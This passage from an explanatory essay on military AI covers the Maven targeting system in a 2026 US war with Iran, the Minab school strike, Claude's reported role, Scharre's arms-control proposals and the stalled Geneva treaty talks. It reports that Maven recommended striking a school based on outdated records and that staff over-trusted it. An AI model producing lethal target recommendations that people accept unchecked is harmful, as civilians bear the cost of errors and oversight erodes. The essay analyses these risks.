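It does suggest that a short introduction to AI could make people trust it too much. This may matter for the Pentagon, where more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, according to an official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

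Maven is the main AI targeting system that the United States has used against Iran since the war began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson explains that the current version, built by Palantir, combines about 179 data feeds. The idea was a digital map on which an officer could click a dot, take its coordinates and target it.

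American officials have spoken openly about using AI in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials also said that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. Many people work at once, and planners had presumably chosen some of the targets before the war, so the 86-second average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

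Reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic model at the centre of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, says that language models speed up the process and don't find targets in images. The narrower role that the Times and Manson describe seems more likely.

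### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, usually described as a girls' school, in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead.

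Airwars (2026) reports that, as of June, the US had not officially admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base. But the New York Times reported in March that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the US responsible and blamed outdated targeting data. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

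The school building was once inside the Guard's compound. It was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, but the military's records still listed the site as a Guard facility. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody saw the note because the relevant computer systems weren't connected.

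The evidence tying AI to the strike comes from anonymous sources. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the internal review said Maven included the school among the sites it recommended attacking that day. They said some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that it had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

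In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, other sources blamed people rather than AI. Retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was only his own assessment.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wall went up before Project Maven existed, so the software didn't create the original error. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven recommended a target based on that error and people approved it. As Semafor points out, a reviewer who had the outdated record and didn't compare satellite photos had little reason to doubt it. Nobody has shown that a slower process without AI would have caught the mistake, although more time and a civilian-harm review would have made that more likely.

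Critics of Maven also cite a 2024 report that it was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are for recognizing objects, which doesn't seem to have been the problem in Minab.

Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If Bloomberg's and CNN's sources are both right, staff accepted the software's recommendations but ignored its warnings. Haste explains this better than automation bias, which is usually understood as trusting machines too much.

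The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This resembles Scharre's idea of using AI to look for false alarms, but it will help only if people act on the warnings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that armies rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

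### Lawful strikes and a more violent war

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks much of this debate starts from the wrong question. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026), she argues that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on whether a system complies with the law, although not everything lawful is ethical. She would rather ask whether what armies are doing now is "likely to propel us into a more violent future". Her point applies to the Israeli statement about Lavender, which defends the strikes mainly on legal grounds. Even if every strike had met the legal test, an army with 37,000 names could still bomb many more homes than one with a few hundred.

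Scharre gives historical examples of new weapons making war both less and more deadly. Guided bombs let air forces hit a bridge or factory without destroying the city around it. The inventor of the Gatling gun, a forerunner of the machine gun, hoped it would save lives by reducing the number of soldiers in battle, but machine guns went on to kill enormous numbers of people in the First World War.

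Nobody knows how many targets the US would have struck without AI, so it is hard to tell whether AI has made the war with Iran more violent. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

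## Can countries agree on limits?

Scharre told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that he thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is "just not realistic" because no major military power has said it would support one. But he also thinks having no international rules for these weapons is dangerous, so he proposes narrower limits that armies might accept.

Scharre objects to a ban mainly because the weapons are too useful. If an enemy jams the radio links of a drone swarm attacking its radars, for example, nobody can approve each target. A ban would also mean telling Ukrainians to give up weapons that might help them in the war, which he says would need "a really strong case". In *Foreign Affairs*, he makes this argument less consistently. He writes that governments are reluctant to give up autonomous weapons because nobody knows their military value yet, and later that a ban is probably futile because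 their value is "simply too great". Either reason could make a government hesitate, but the two are hard to reconcile.

### Why the limits on submarines failed

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times to the present. It concludes that a limit is most likely to work when governments want it and can keep it. Governments are more likely to want a limit if the weapon seems horrible and has little military value. To keep it, they need a clear line between what they may and may not do, a rule that armies can follow in practice, and a way to check on each other. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree. During a war, fear that the enemy will retaliate restrains armies more than international disapproval does.

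The ban on lasers that permanently blind people has held. The ban is simple, and armies can win without such lasers. The limits on submarines failed. Rules from the 1930s required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking the ship. But a submarine had little room for them and was vulnerable on the surface, so obeying the rule made it much less useful. Scharre told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that the United States declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

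A rule that a person must approve every target could fail for the same reason wherever the enemy jams the link between the operator and the weapon, although terminal guidance makes the rule easier to follow.

### Weapons that target people

Scharre's most ambitious proposal is to ban autonomous weapons that target people. An army could still send autonomous drones to find and destroy tanks, ships or radars, even with people inside them, but not to hunt soldiers.

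His best argument is that a crew can climb out of a tank and run away, but "you can't stop being a person". This matters if the weapon makes a mistake or a soldier wants to surrender, since software may not be able to tell whether a surrender is genuine. He also expects more public support for this ban and thinks armies would lose less by accepting it. People move slowly enough for a human to approve attacks on them, whereas an incoming missile may not leave enough time.

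The war in Ukraine weakens the last of these arguments. As Scharre acknowledges, both armies there use drones against individual soldiers and jam the links to each other's drones, so they have a military reason to want autonomous ones. The ban he proposes would have covered the drones that reportedly hunted Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. In 2024 Scharre suggested that states ban such weapons "before their use becomes widespread", which is still possible but probably won't be for much longer.

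A country breaking the ban would be hard to catch because the same drone can hunt tanks or soldiers, depending on its software. An army could encrypt the drone's list of target types, which the Russians failed to do in Zaporizhzhia, or claim that a pilot had chosen the target. Large-scale use would be harder to hide, particularly if drones kept killing soldiers in places where jamming had cut off every pilot.

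A rival might accept the ban to protect its own soldiers. But the bargain is worse for an army short of pilots, such as Ukraine's.

Scharre also proposes a minimum level of human involvement for all autonomous weapons. Before authorizing an attack, a person would need enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack was lawful. The weapon could operate only within a limited area and time, and only against certain kinds of target. The rule would prohibit releasing drones to roam indefinitely but allow sending one to hunt tanks in a particular valley. Scharre accepts that it would legitimize weapons that complied with it.

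The United States would give up little, because Directive 3000.09 already contains similar requirements. But breaches would be even harder to prove than breaches of the ban on targeting people, because they would depend on what the commander knew. Outsiders would need to see the orders and intelligence behind an attack, which armies rarely release.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

When 80,000 Hours asked Scharre which single binding limit on AI in nuclear command would make him feel safest, he chose human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He called this "a really low bar to clear". The limit would forbid a system that launched missiles by itself after detecting an attack, but still allow AI to track missile launchers or help officers check a warning.

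A Soviet system called Perimeter came close to this line. Once activated, it used sensors to monitor for signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet soil. If they detected an attack and the country's leaders did not respond, the system would pass the authority to launch to a fairly junior officer in a bunker. According to Scharre, Russian officials said in 2018 that Perimeter was still working and had been upgraded. The officer would still make the final decision, so Russia could sign a promise of human control and keep the system. A useful agreement would have to define human control.

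Countries have made more progress on human control of nuclear weapons than on Scharre's other proposals. In early 2024 he wrote that Britain and the United States had committed to it, while China and Russia had not. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. France has made a similar public statement, which leaves Russia as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council without one. In late 2025 Scharre still called the US-Chinese agreement "really significant" and wanted to build on it, but he said it was uncertain what even the American policy meant in practice. An official who has minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may have no more control than the officers who approved Lavender's targets.

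Scharre has no good answer to how countries could check on each other. They can count missile silos from outside, but the role of AI depends on software and procedures, and no government will let a rival inspect those because the rival might discover weaknesses. He argues that this matters less if each country believes automatic launch is unwise anyway. The United States gave up biological weapons on similar grounds, even though other countries may have kept secret programmes.

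This is a good reason for a government that expects its weapons to survive a first strike. A government that fears losing its leaders or missiles within minutes is more tempted to automate, which is presumably why the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

### Testing, circuit breakers and rules for drones at sea

Scharre wants the United States to share good methods for testing military AI, just as it already shares how it conducts legal reviews of new weapons without releasing the results. His proposal would not forbid anything, but rivals might use the testing methods because accidents don't benefit anyone.

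His precedent is a lock called a permissive action link, which prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. He told the Carnegie Council that the United States gave this technology to its competitors because a bomb in the hands of a rogue Soviet commander would have endangered Americans too. The comparison is a little generous, because better testing makes a drone more effective as well as safer, while a lock only makes a bomb safer. Washington would therefore have reason to hold back some of its testing methods.

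A "human circuit breaker" would limit how much a weapon could do before it needed a person's approval to continue. A swarm might be allowed to attack five targets, then have to stop until an officer authorized more. This would limit the damage from one side's malfunctioning weapons, though it would not let anyone stop a flash war from outside. Armies have a selfish reason to build such limits into their weapons, since a malfunction could hit their own troops or start a war they don't want.

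Rivals could not easily tell whether a weapon had a circuit breaker. An army might also remove it during a war, because a swarm that has to wait for permission is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. A circuit breaker would probably work best in a crisis, before either side had decided to fight.

Scharre has the same situation in mind when he proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement". In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Scharre wants similar rules for drones, so that countries know how each other's machines will behave. In March 2023 an American Reaper drone crashed after a Russian fighter jet interfered with it over the Black Sea, and an autonomous drone might have fired back.

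This looks like the most achievable of Scharre's military proposals. Ships and aircraft can record how close a drone came and what it did, so a country can check compliance without inspecting its rival's software. Neither side has to give up a weapon. Scharre doesn't expect countries to follow the rules during a war, but the rules would help countries trying to avoid one.

### The case for a binding treaty

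Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organizations, wants much more than this. It campaigns for a legally binding treaty, and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, says delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

Part of the case for limits is moral. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) that machines should never decide who lives and dies on a battlefield. If she is right, letting them decide would be wrong even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Campaigners also argue that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably and kill the wrong people. The Red Cross says existing humanitarian law does not sufficiently address their specific risks. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want rules soon, before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

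Voluntary promises have not filled this gap. In late 2023 the United States led more than 40 countries in endorsing a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and more than 50 governments had joined by February 2024. The declaration contains general guidelines, such as adequate testing, and has no legal force. Scharre approves of its principles but, much like the campaigners, says it lacks meaningful restrictions on autonomous weapons that target people and on autonomy in nuclear operations.

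The United States, Russia and Israel oppose a treaty because they say existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so an army that released drones into a crowd of civilians would be breaking it even without a new treaty. The Straits Times reports that the United States prefers guidelines and proposed another five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia had not publicly stated its position before the November talks, but had resisted binding rules in the past.

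Scharre accepts part of this argument. He told the Carnegie Council that armies can clearly use autonomous weapons lawfully, and that the question is whether they will. But he thinks history supports having both general laws and rules for particular weapons. For example, Scharre and Lamberth note that states have banned weapons that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect, even though humanitarian law already forbids superfluous injury. It is easier to tell whether an army has used a banned type of weapon than whether an injury was superfluous.

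A treaty doesn't guarantee restraint, as the submarine rules showed. Its main advantage over a declaration is that governments would have to agree on a limit and answer for violating it. Agreeing on one is difficult while they still disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon.

### What happened in Geneva

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Most supported legally binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, and the chair suggested a two-year mandate to write a binding protocol. Britain, Germany and France reportedly favoured a compromise that would leave open whether the result would be legally binding.

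*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this proposal shrank. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, which threw the conference into disarray. A clear majority backed the chair's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark text that diplomats haven't agreed on. On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that meant.

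During the last night, the majority gave up its demand for a binding protocol. At around 2 am, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized any negotiations. By 3:30 am, both phrases were gone. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

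*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, confirms that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty.

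The CCW decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Russia could accept no agreement, while the majority wanted at least some agreement and so made most of the concessions. It is harder to tell how much the United States would have accepted. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text, but the objections he describes from the last night came from Russia.

Losing the word "negotiate" may matter less than the campaigners' anger suggests, because Russia could have vetoed the final treaty anyway. But a mandate to negotiate prohibitions would at least have settled the purpose of the talks. Now countries can spend the next two years arguing about whether to have any prohibitions.

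### Ways around the veto

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. One option is the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In November 2023 its First Committee voted to ask the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons, which campaigners hoped would lead to a mandate for negotiations. Governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as supporters of the ban on cluster munitions did.

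Either route could produce a treaty without Russia's consent, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. Scharre calls a ban "meaningless" without the major military powers. Yet in the same article he counts the ban on cluster munitions as a relative success, although neither the United States nor Russia has joined it. A treaty can restrain its members and stigmatize a weapon even if some countries stay out.

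This would do much less for people in Ukraine, where both armies have used cluster munitions despite that ban. Scharre and Lamberth argue that even partly successful limits can reduce harm. A treaty on autonomous weapons might keep them out of some armies, but it would not remove the pressure on Russia and Ukraine to match each other's drones.

### Anthropic's limit

A company can set a limit without waiting for countries to agree. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which led to its public dispute with the Pentagon. The refusal had little immediate effect if Horowitz is right that the Pentagon wasn't considering that use.

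Anthropic's limit has some of the same weaknesses as a treaty. The two sides can disagree about what its loose wording covers. The company can detect some misuse of its models, but it caught the freelance Russian team only after they had built their drone-swarm software. The Pentagon can also look for another supplier.

The limit also allows AI targeting as long as people make the final decision, which fits Claude's reported role in the war with Iran.
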